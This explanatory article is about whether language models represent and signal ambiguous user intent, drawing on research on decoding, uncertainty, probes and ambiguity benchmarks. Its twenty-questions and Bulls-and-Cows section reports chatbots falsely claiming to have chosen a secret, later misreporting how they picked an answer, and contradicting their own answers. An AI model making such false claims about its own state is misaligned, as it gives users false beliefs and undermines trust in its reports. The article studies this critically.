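# Can language models represent and signal unresolved intent rather than output the most probable completion?

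## What a language model computes and what it outputs

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that computes probabilities for text. Given a question, it computes how probable each possible next word is, and through that how probable every possible reply is. The user gets one reply, which normally doesn't show what else the probabilities contained, such as a good chance that the question meant something different. A model might represent several meanings or answers without settling on one, and it might also tell the user that it is doing so. It could have either ability without the other.

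*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The question includes no year, so it has two readings (meanings that a sentence or request allows). "Scarlett Johansson" is correct for the 2016 film but doesn't help someone who has just watched the 1967 one.

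### From probabilities to one text

Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each step, the model takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This produces positive probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

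The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If "Sterling" has probability 0.5 as the first token of a reply, and "Holloway" has probability 0.99 after "Sterling", the two-word reply has probability 0.495.

The network in a language model outputs a whole probability distribution over possible next tokens, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes as "a measure, not a point". Choosing a token from that distribution is a separate decision, called decoding. The paper therefore warns against saying that the model predicts the best next word.

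Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. The same prompt therefore always gives the same text, which tends to be flat and to fall into loops. Greedy decoding also does not reliably find the most probable text. Suppose one opening word has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.5, while another opening word has 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first word and produces a text with probability 0.30, missing one with 0.36. Beam search looks for the most probable whole text by keeping several partial texts going at once. According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems no longer use it, because the most probable text in open-ended writing is usually dull and repetitive.

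Chatbots instead sample from the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into segments as long as each token's probability. The most probable token is chosen most often, but not always. Before sampling, two settings adjust the probabilities. Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 become roughly 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19 at T = 2. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, often between 0.9 and 0.95, and removes the rest. According to Aboulalaâ, combining the two is the norm in 2026, and the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google programming interfaces default to a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

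So a chatbot's reply is usually drawn from the probable completions and is not always the most probable one. For the snake question, this makes less difference than one might hope. Greedy decoding gives every user the same actor's name, while sampling gives some users Holloway and others Johansson, with no trace of the alternative. In both cases the model commits, meaning that its text settles on one reading or answer and drops the others.

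### How an early token fixes a reading

Decoding picks a token and adds it to the input, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next position. Aboulalaâ calls this the feedback loop, in which the model's earlier random draws affect its later ones. At the start of the reply, Johansson's name may have had a probability of 0.4. After "Sterling", the token "Johansson" has a probability close to zero, and the reply is unlikely to refer to the 2016 film.

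The model can also commit to one film before it names the actor. If a reply opens with "In the 1967 animated film", the year identifies the film, and the rest of the reply, including the actor's name and any remark about the plot, continues a text about that film. If the user then asks who voiced the bear, the model will probably stay with the same film because the earlier reply is still in the input. A reply that opens with "The voice of Kaa is that of" could still refer to either film for a few more tokens, but this only postpones the choice.

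In that last opening, the first token, "The", might have a probability of 0.95 even though many different actors could still be named. The distribution over the next token is therefore a poor guide to the answer distribution, which is the set of probabilities of the different answers a model would give if asked the same thing many times. Estimating the answer distribution requires separating the answer from its wording, either by sampling many complete replies or by constraining the format so that the answer comes first.

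### Where the probabilities come from

Models get their probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text. The model predicts the next token at every position, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that actually follows more probable. Most contexts have several correct continuations, Aboulalaâ notes, and a system that had to name one of them would be penalized whenever another appeared. Pretraining therefore doesn't push a model towards a single answer. If half of the texts that pose the snake question went on to name Holloway and two fifths named Johansson, a model would get the lowest penalty by reproducing those shares.

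This pressure favours calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the stated thing is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare it to weather forecasting. It rains on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain. But pretraining calibrates the probability that a given token comes next. Aboulalaâ stresses that this differs from the probability that an assertion is true, and that a model could match token frequencies perfectly while giving a high probability to a popular falsehood.

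Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Typically, people or automatic graders score replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. In the standard formulation that Aboulalaâ sets out, the new probability of a reply is proportional to the old one multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β controls how far the model can move from its original distribution. The result is still a probability distribution, but it can differ greatly from the original. If the reward for asking "Which film?" is 3β lower than the reward for a direct answer, the odds of the question against the direct answer fall by a factor of e³, about 20, and if it is 3β higher, they rise by the same factor. Whether a model asks for clarification therefore depends heavily on what graders reward, and Kalai and colleagues found that most of the popular benchmarks they examined mark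 replies only as right or wrong, with no credit for a request for clarification.

### Identical numbers, different problems

Give an imaginary model three possible answers to the snake question: Holloway with probability 0.5, Johansson with 0.4, and some third name, a wrong one, with 0.1. Entropy is a number for how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p ln p = 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230 ≈ 0.94 nats

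Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one outcome is certain and can't exceed ln 3, about 1.10, for three outcomes, so 0.94 nats indicates high uncertainty.

A question with only one reading and one correct answer can produce the same entropy. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, their first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. If the imaginary model gave three dates probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy would again be 0.94 nats, because entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on what they are probabilities of. The same is true of any other score computed from those three numbers alone.

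Yet the two cases call for opposite behaviour. With the snake, the system should ask which film the user means. With the birthday, asking the user is pointless, because somebody who knew the date would probably not be asking for it, so the system should look it up or admit that it does not know. The risk of guessing also differs. In the film case, nine tenths of the probability is on names that are correct for one film or the other, whereas in the birthday case at most half is on the right date, and possibly none.

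The difference does exist in the mathematics, one level down. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, write a model's output distribution as an average over the tasks that the user may have in mind. The same sum works for readings:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reading | question) × P(answer | reading)

Suppose the imaginary model assigns probability 5/9 to the 1967 film and 4/9 to the 2016 film. Once the film is fixed, it names the right actor with probability 0.9 and the third name with probability 0.1. Multiplying out gives exactly 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three names. If the user supplies the year, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops from 0.94 to 0.33 nats. The birthday question has a single reading with weight 1, so the user has no meaning to clarify and the entropy stays at 0.94. The left-hand side of the equation is the same for both questions, so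 it is not enough to tell whether a question is ambiguous.

Statisticians have long distinguished aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or variety in the thing itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a coin toss and tomorrow's temperature. Its epistemic example is a small OpenAI model that gave the seventh decimal of the square root of 2 as 6 instead of 5, an error that more training data could have fixed. Researchers usually class ambiguity as aleatoric. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) does so on the grounds that a model may know the answer and still produce several valid responses to an ambiguous question.

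That classification doesn't fit conversation well. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, but a chatbot can reduce it with a question such as "Which film?" Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty becomes subjective once a system can get clarification from its user. They also show that specialists already define "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in contradictory ways. Naming the cases by what is missing is clearer. An ambiguous request has two or more readings that call for different responses. In a knowledge gap, the question is clear and has an answer, but the model has not reliably learned it.

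More training can close a knowledge gap, but Kirchhof and colleagues argue that it cannot remove ambiguity, because only the user has the missing information. This is right about the individual user, although a model could still learn which film most people mean. Ambiguous requests are also common. They cite an earlier count in which 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, were ambiguous.

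The two problems can also overlap. If a model's training covered only the 2016 film, the question is still ambiguous, but the model can give only one answer. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish world ambiguity, which covers all the correct answers to a question, from model ambiguity, which covers those a particular model can supply. Under their rule, the model should ask the user if it has two or more answers, answer if it has one, and abstain if it has none. This rule is slightly too simple, because a model may have information about the older film but not its cast, and mentioning the film would still help the user. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer.

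### Four things that can be open

A distribution can be spread out because the user's meaning is unclear, as with the snake, or because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, as with the birthday. It can also be spread out because a request has several correct answers. If a user asks for the name of any film with a talking snake in it, the request is clear, and the model may be able to name a dozen such films. Any of them would be correct, so the user doesn't need to clarify.

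Finally, what a model will say can be undetermined even when the meaning, the facts and the answer are settled. "Sterling Holloway", "It was Sterling Holloway" and "Holloway did" carry the same information but begin with different tokens. A model about to write the first line of a story has no fact to look up and no instruction to interpret, but its text is still undetermined until it samples the tokens. Aboulalaâ contrasts the sharply peaked distribution after "The capital of France is" with the flat one after "The story begins with". The flatness in the second case is not a defect and does not require a warning to the user.

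All four kinds of openness affect the same next-token distribution, so its raw entropy is a poor guide to whether a model should stop and ask. Some methods therefore first group sampled answers by meaning, to remove at least the differences in wording.

### Representing and signalling

A model represents an alternative if its internal state or its probabilities carry information about that alternative, and signals it if the output makes that information available to the user. The imaginary model that gives Holloway a probability of 0.5 and Johansson 0.4 represents both answers. If it replies "Sterling Holloway", it does not signal the other film, and the user cannot tell from the reply that a second actor was nearly as probable.

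A next-token predictor has to produce one text, but that text can acknowledge several readings, so this silence is not built into the design. The model can reply "It depends which film you mean" or name both actors with their years, since both replies are sequences of tokens. Tang and colleagues point out that a model assigns some probability to every sequence, unless truncation such as top-p intervenes. Kalai and colleagues argue against treating word-by-word prediction as the root of the problem, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. They list hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking questions among the ways a model can express uncertainty.

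A model that can signal unresolved intent may still be unlikely to do so. Suppose that "Sterling" opens the reply with probability 0.49, "Scarlett" with 0.39, a third name with 0.10, and "It", the first token of "It depends", with 0.02. Greedy decoding never produces "It depends", and plain sampling produces it about once in fifty replies. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 excludes it because the three names already add up to 0.98. A model can thus represent two readings and be able to express the ambiguity, yet never do so under greedy or top-p decoding. Post-training could make the signal more likely by moving probability from the names to "It", without changing how the model generates text.

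A model might also fail in the opposite way, writing "It depends which film you mean" because such sentences are common in similar contexts, even though it assigns almost all its probability to one answer. Kirchhof and colleagues worry more generally that the alternatives a model states may merely repeat lists from the training data instead of reflecting the model's "actual internal belief state". They have the same concern about questions to the user. A customer-service model may ask for a detail that the customer has already supplied because agents in its training data usually ask for it at that point. Since the sentence looks the same whether or not the model represents two readings, researchers need to compare the signal with what the model represents, as well as find out when models produce it.

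## Twenty questions with a model that has chosen no object

In the snake example, the user has a film in mind and the model has to work out which one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a guessing game that reverses these roles. A person tells a chatbot to "think of an object without saying what it is" and then asks yes-or-no questions. The chatbot agrees, answers the questions, and names an object when the person gives up.

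A human player would pick an object at the start and check each question against it. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the chatbot picks nothing. It writes something like "OK, I've thought of one" without naming an object, then makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones. Users can check this by regenerating the reply that reveals the object, if the chat interface allows it. The chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, whereas a player who had chosen at the start would have to name the same one again.

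### A game with four objects

Suppose that the object must be an owl, a penguin, a salmon or a drum, and that the model favours none of them.

| Question | Reply | Chance of that reply | Objects that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | "I've thought of one" | – | owl, penguin, salmon, drum |
| Is it an animal? | Yes | 3/4 | owl, penguin, salmon |
| Can it fly? | No | 2/3 | penguin, salmon |
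| What was it? | A penguin | 1/2 | penguin |

The entropy over the objects falls from ln 4, about 1.39 nats, to 1.10, then 0.69, then zero. Regenerating the last reply gives "a salmon" half the time. If the person asks "Does it have feathers?" before giving up, the model can answer yes or no, and either answer leaves only one object.

Multiplying the three chances gives 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4. A player who picked at random before the first question would also have a 1/4 chance of picking the penguin, so nobody watching the game could tell the two players apart. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) show in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that this holds for any undecided player that keeps its answers consistent and draws them with the right probabilities. In their simulation of a number game, guessers needed 5.92 attempts on average against either kind of player.

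### What "superposition" means here

Shanahan and colleagues describe the objects that still fit as existing "in superposition", a term from quantum physics that they use for an ordinary probability distribution. They warn that it describes the model's behaviour from the outside, and they take no position on whether the model explicitly represents the separate possibilities. A model could produce every reply in the table without storing a list containing "penguin" and "salmon", because it only has to compute a fitting reply when one is due. Such a model represents both objects in the sense that it gives each some probability of being the final reply.

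The game is an analogy for how chatbots play characters. A chatbot's opening instructions fit many possible characters, and each further line of dialogue rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues therefore compare the chatbot to an improvising actor rather than one who has studied a part. They were writing mainly about models that had not been post-trained. Post-training makes some characters far more probable than others.

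### Why the choice isn't hidden somewhere

The model is unlikely to have chosen an object and kept the choice somewhere in its circuits, because a chatbot's internal activity at each turn depends only on the tokens so far and on its weights, the numbers set during training. The hardware stores intermediate results to save time, but Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that these also follow from the tokens and weights.

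Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes a demonstration in which the user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The system uses greedy decoding until the user asks for the number, and samples only the final answer. Different runs can then give different numbers, although the model was in the same state in every run until it began that answer. So no run can have contained its own secret number.

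A model can still lean towards an answer, and may favour 7 every time. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) cites research reporting that Claude similarly plans a rhyme word before completing the line. But the model's leaning is the same in every conversation with the same text, so it isn't a choice made for one particular game.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove this point in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose two secret words both fit the conversation, and the next guess requires a different reply for each. An agent that sees only the public conversation has the same reply probabilities in both cases, so it can't be reliably right in both. The proof assumes that either word could be the secret, so it doesn't apply to a model that picks the same word in every game, which could play faithfully without any memory.

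A chatbot that hasn't chosen an object is therefore making a false statement when it writes "I've thought of one," and it gives no sign that it is undecided. If it later writes "I was thinking of a penguin," it misreports how it arrived at the penguin. A comment in the forum discussion *there is no one there* compares the model's position to waking up with no memory and reading a transcript in which you said you had come up with a number. Unlike the model, the person in this comparison presumably did come up with one.

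### Testing for contradiction and for commitment

Shanahan and colleagues assumed that the chatbot keeps its answers consistent. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a version of twenty questions that asks the model to pick a secret noun from a list of 80 to 100. The model loses only if it contradicts an earlier answer. Across 400 games, Gemini 2.0 Pro stayed consistent in 95.5%, the cheaper Flash in 91.2% and Flash-Lite in 82.5%. A model that never chose a noun could score 100%, so these results are not evidence that the models committed to one.

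A model's answers can become inconsistent when they are harder to work out. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT Voice. In this game, the host picks a five-digit number without repeated digits and scores each guess by how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. ChatGPT claimed to have a number in every game but always contradicted itself, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the guesser tried it, ChatGPT replied that only two of the digits were right. At the end of four games, it named a number that contradicted at least four of its own answers. In the other game, it said that it had forgotten the number.

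The superposition picture implies more consistency than ChatGPT showed in these games, since it kept answering when no number fitted any more, though five games on one account are a small sample. Small error rates also add up over a game. In the simulation, a host that respected its earlier answers on 95% of turns contradicted itself in 12% of games.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, tested whether models had actually chosen a number. They gave each model a conversation in which the assistant had already said it was thinking of a number from 1 to 10. They then asked "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" 200 times, and did the same for each of the other numbers. If a player picks a number each time and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" should add up to one. Eleven of the 17 models almost always answered "no", so their totals were below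 0.05.

With a range of ten numbers, one version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but its total was 2.18 with three numbers and 0.005 with forty, so the good result at ten looks like a coincidence. Even a total of exactly one would not prove commitment, since an undecided player could reach it by answering "yes" to each number a tenth of the time. The set-up also put reasoning models at a disadvantage, because the researchers had written the assistant's first reply, which left the models no turn in which to choose.

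In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues told models to imagine an object, then asked them up to 250 questions comparing it with other things. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. When the researchers told it what the object was, it still contradicted itself in 158, so most of those failures can't be due to the model not having chosen an object.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, copied the conversation after every turn and asked the model in the copy which of ten candidates it had selected. In the number version, GPT-4o never visibly contradicted itself, yet the candidate it named changed at least once in every game and on 43% of turns. They used a temperature of 0 for GPT-4o, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that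 the answer only shows which candidate the model favours after reading the question, so there may have been no earlier belief to drift. The objection is sound, but it doesn't weaken the evidence against an early choice.

Baldelli and colleagues used a stricter test in Hangman, where the host picks a secret word and the guesser proposes letters. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was one of five candidates that fitted the letters so far. A committed host should confirm the word it revealed and deny the other four. Four open-weight models playing from the public conversation alone did this in 2% to 12% of their 50 games each. Some denied every word, while others confirmed several.

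### Choosing in a hidden scratchpad

Shanahan and colleagues noted that the chatbot can easily fix this problem by recording an object in an internal monologue that the user doesn't see. Reasoning models already write hidden text before they reply, so such a model can write "I'll take the penguin" there and then tell the user it's ready. From then on, "penguin" is among the tokens that shape every answer. "Can it fly?" now has one correct answer instead of two acceptable ones, regenerating the last reply should give the penguin again, and the model is telling the truth if it says "I was thinking of a penguin".

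Writing the choice down makes a large difference. In Shkolnikov's test with ten options, the model's probabilities stayed spread out after it was told to choose secretly, but about 99.9% of the probability went to the chosen option once that option was in the context. When Baldelli and colleagues kept all the hidden reasoning from turn to turn, their four models passed the Hangman test in 82% to 98% of games. In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote their selected object in a labelled field at every turn of a twenty-questions game, and none ever denied all the remaining candidates when the prompt contained no threat or penalty.

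The hidden text only helps if the system keeps it. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that many systems discard reasoning after each turn, while newer Claude models keep it by default and OpenAI lets developers carry it over. Without it, the model starts the next turn having said it is ready, but with no record of the object it chose. Baldelli and colleagues got similar results in Hangman with about a tenth of the text, using short private notes that the system fed back to the model at every turn.

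But memory was not always enough. In another of their tests, each model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. One model passed only 16% of the time, even when all its reasoning was kept.

A scratchpad moves the commitment earlier, where the user can't see it. It doesn't help a model keep several objects open, and the user still can't tell from the answers whether the model chose one. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that the system pick the number and publish a code computed from it before the first guess, so that the user can check the number against the code at the end. They suggest that an assistant with no way to store the number should say at the start that it can't hold a secret. In trials by Baldelli and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted when asked that they hadn't chosen a word.

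### The objection that models mean nothing

A model that writes "penguin" in a scratchpad may still not intend anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions. They think language models can't plausibly have such intentions, and conclude that the models' outputs have no literal meaning.

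Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise by imagining that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They judge her statement false, even though her listeners would naturally interpret it as true, so her intention must help determine what she said. They add that if Sita didn't know which kind of bat it was, it would be very strange for her to assert the sentence. They extend the argument to unambiguous words, since any string of marks could mean anything under some convention and a speaker has to pick out one of these conventions.

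The second premise rests on how models work. Sita has two concepts for "bat", and one of them causes her to speak. They argue that a model encodes the word as the same list of numbers whichever bat the text is about, and that its training only teaches it to predict tokens. The claim about encoding holds for the first step of processing, but later layers mix in the context, so the internal activity at "bat" differs between a text about caves and one about cricket. The claim is stronger when the context leaves both readings open.

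Most of the replies they discuss target the first premise. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a speaker can refer to the mathematician Peano by picking up his name from a community that uses it, and that models do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Cappelen and Dever hold that a word refers to the main cause of the information behind it, which works badly for a name like "Muhammad" that millions of people share. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, as the meaning of "and" lies in its rules of inference. The counterargument is that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without meaning "and".

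Lederman and Mahowald compare models to photocopiers, whose copies have meaning although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves an author's text, whereas a model trained on the same word patterns would produce the same output even if English words meant something else. But a photocopier would also produce the same copies in that case, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. Their better point is that a model's new sentence has no single original whose meaning it could preserve. Even if one of these replies succeeds for words in general, it doesn't settle which kind of bat an ambiguous sentence is about, because the community uses the word for both.

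If the objection holds, the model in the guessing game has no unresolved intent, because it has no intent to resolve. Users still have intents. Somebody who asks about the snake means one of the films, and a model can give probability to both readings without meaning anything itself. Readers also give the model's text what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning" by treating it as the words of a competent speaker. On their view, "I was thinking of a penguin" is strictly neither true nor false, but a reader who takes it in the ordinary way forms a false belief about the game. Signalling unresolved intent would then mean giving users correct beliefs about which readings or answers were still open.

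## Sentences with two readings, in the output and inside the network

In the guessing game, regenerating the last reply shows the objects that were still possible. Aina and Linzen (*The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, 2021) applied the same method to grammar. They gave a model the opening of a sentence that allows two grammatical analyses, sampled 100 completions, and counted how many followed each analysis. They tested the smallest GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word and updates a running summary.

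### Two analyses of an unfinished sentence

The opening "The employees understood the contract" can continue with "well", which makes the contract the object of "understood", or with "would be changed very soon", which makes it the subject of a new clause. GPT-2 completed a similar opening, "The scientist proved the theory", both ways, with "through two experiments" and with "was correct". Across 20 openings of this type, an average of 27% of GPT-2's completions and 19% of the LSTM's used the new-clause reading. The share varied a lot between openings, and for a few the new-clause reading was more common.

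Other constructions gave different splits. Completions of "Even though the band left the party" usually treat "the party" as the object of "left" and continue with something like "I stayed", but "the party" can also be the subject of the main clause, as in "the party went on for another hour". Only 3% of GPT-2's completions and 4% of the LSTM's used the second reading. In "Mary thinks that the pants suit", "suit" is a noun if the sentence continues with "is pretty" and a verb if it continues with "me well". About 40% of completions for openings like this one used the word as a verb, though the share again varied widely between openings.

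A word that rules out one reading usually moved nearly all completions to the other. With "that" before "the contract", or "would" after it, the share of completions with the new-clause reading rose to almost 100%. Changing "the pants" to "these pants" should force the verb reading, but it worked less well. For some openings of this type, more than half of the completions still had the noun reading.

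GPT-2 sometimes continued a sentence as if a reading that had been ruled out still held. In "As the couple danced the tango began", "the tango" has to start the main clause. GPT-2 continued with "the paparazzi swooned", which adds another main clause, as if the couple were still dancing the tango. About 25% of GPT-2's completions of such openings contained this error, compared with 0.01% when a comma also marked the start of the main clause. Aina and Linzen attribute the error to a lingering effect of the first reading.

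So even a very small model spreads its probability over two readings, while each completion normally follows only one. Sampling only from the more probable tokens hides some of this spread. With a top-p threshold of 0.6, GPT-2's average for the contract-type openings fell from 27% to 22%.

### AmbiEnt and finished sentences

A sentence can stay ambiguous even after it is finished. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs for testing whether models recognize such ambiguity. Each pair is labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it, or leaves it open. About 35% of the pairs are ambiguous, meaning that different readings give different labels.

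One pair is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and "The cat was not hit by a car". If "I'm afraid" means "I'm worried", the second sentence may still be true. If it means "I'm sorry to tell you", the second sentence is false. Nine crowdworkers split seven to two when they had to choose one label, but they all agreed once the first sentence was reworded to make either reading explicit. Defining ambiguity by its consequences also avoids having to list every possible analysis of a sentence. Liu and colleagues cite a collection in which 5% of sentences had at least 650,000 analyses.

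In the first AmbiEnt test, models had to write out each sentence's possible readings and label each one. Crowdworkers accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts, compared with about 90% of the readings in the dataset. The 32% may be too high, because models sometimes forced a reading without finding the ambiguity. Given "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT repeated the sentence for each reading, adding in one that he therefore follows his dreams and in the other that he therefore does not.

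In the second test, models judged statements about what a sentence may, cannot or can only mean. GPT-4 was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For 76% of the pairs of readings, GPT-4 accepted that the sentence may mean either one, but also that it can only mean the first and that it can only mean the second.

The third test didn't require the model to say anything about ambiguity. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 continuations of each spelled-out reading and measured how much less probable they became after the ambiguous sentence:

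D = average of [ln P(continuation | reading) − ln P(continuation | ambiguous sentence)]

If the model treats the ambiguous sentence as a mixture in which this reading has weight w, D can't exceed ln(1/w). This limit is 0.69 nats when w is 0.5 and 3.5 nats when w is 0.03. If the model gives this reading no weight, D can be much larger. To pass, a model needed a smaller D for every true reading than for a distractor, which was the ambiguous sentence with one noun swapped, such as "library" for "school".

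FLAN-T5, the smallest model they tested, passed for 81% of sentences, against 33% for random guessing. Crowdworkers had accepted none of its attempts to write out the readings, so its probabilities carried information about readings that it couldn't express when asked. The test is lenient, though, because a reading with a small weight can still score better than a sentence about the wrong building. Liu and colleagues couldn't run this test on GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface didn't provide the probabilities.

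Somewhat newer models also did poorly on AmbiEnt. In *Correct-Detect* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B detected the ambiguity in 0% to 21% of cases on a set of 62 pairs. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better on a different collection, where it can be unclear whom a pronoun refers to. It detected 73% of the ambiguous cases with one prompt and 84% with another, but answered only 42% and 36% of the clear cases correctly, respectively. A model that called every sentence ambiguous would detect all the ambiguity and get every clear case wrong, so a detection rate means little without the accuracy on clear cases. All three models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

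### What a probe can show

Failing to describe two readings doesn't prove that a model lacks them, so researchers also look inside the network. At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a property from this list. A common version computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w gives a weight to each of its numbers, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit w and b on sentences that they have labelled, for instance as ambiguous or clear, and then test the probe on new ones.

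An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the model's internal activity, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, although the model needs no plan to produce it. The property a probe detects may also be a by-product of something else in the input. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the output changes.

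### Neurons that mark a question as ambiguous

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) paired ambiguous questions such as "Who was the president in 1989?" with versions that supplied the missing detail, here "in Russia". Probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters distinguished the two kinds with 91% to 97% accuracy. Most of this signal came from very few neurons (single numbers in the hidden state): one in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. The same neurons carried the signal in two separate collections of questions.

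Next, they changed these neurons while the models processed ambiguous questions that the models had previously answered directly. On one collection, Llama then declined to answer or asked for clarification in 52% of cases, Mistral in 18% and Gemma in 13%. Changing the whole hidden state raised these rates to 63%, 69% and 54%. Pushing the neurons the other way turned refusals and requests for clarification into direct answers in 56% of cases for Llama and about 20% for the other two. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, which would fit with a signal that is present but too weak to affect the reply.

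These neurons may encode question length rather than ambiguity. Supplying a missing detail makes a question longer, so ambiguous questions tend to be shorter. The probes read activity averaged over all the tokens, and many language models have a few neurons with huge values at the first token and small values elsewhere. The average for such a neuron shrinks as the question gets longer, which would make it a good detector of short questions. The probes were already accurate within the first five layers, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits early recognition of ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers also labelled 89% to 99% of 1,000 mostly clear trivia questions correctly, but trivia questions tend to be long, so length could explain that result too. Comparing ambiguous and clear questions of equal length would be a better test.

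The interventions have a similar problem. To find the direction of the push, Zhang and colleagues compared clear questions that a model had answered with ambiguous ones that it had declined to answer or asked the user to clarify. The push may therefore make the model more reluctant to answer without making it represent the question as ambiguous. Even if the neurons encode ambiguity, one number can't specify which presidents the question might be about.

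### A network that tracks several possibilities

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found a much richer representation in a tiny transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it on text from artificial sources whose workings they knew exactly.

Their simplest illustration is a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which of the three positions comes next, so they assign each a probability. After each digit, they multiply each position's probability by the chance that it would produce that digit, move the probabilities one position along, and rescale them to sum to one.

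| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The digits "1, 0" have two readings. Either the 1 was random and the 0 fixed, or the reverse. The digits "0, 1" have only one reading, and the digit after them really is random. The next-token distribution is the same after both sequences, just as an ambiguous question and a knowledge gap can produce the same answer probabilities. But a good predictor has to distinguish the two sequences, because they lead to different predictions one digit later.

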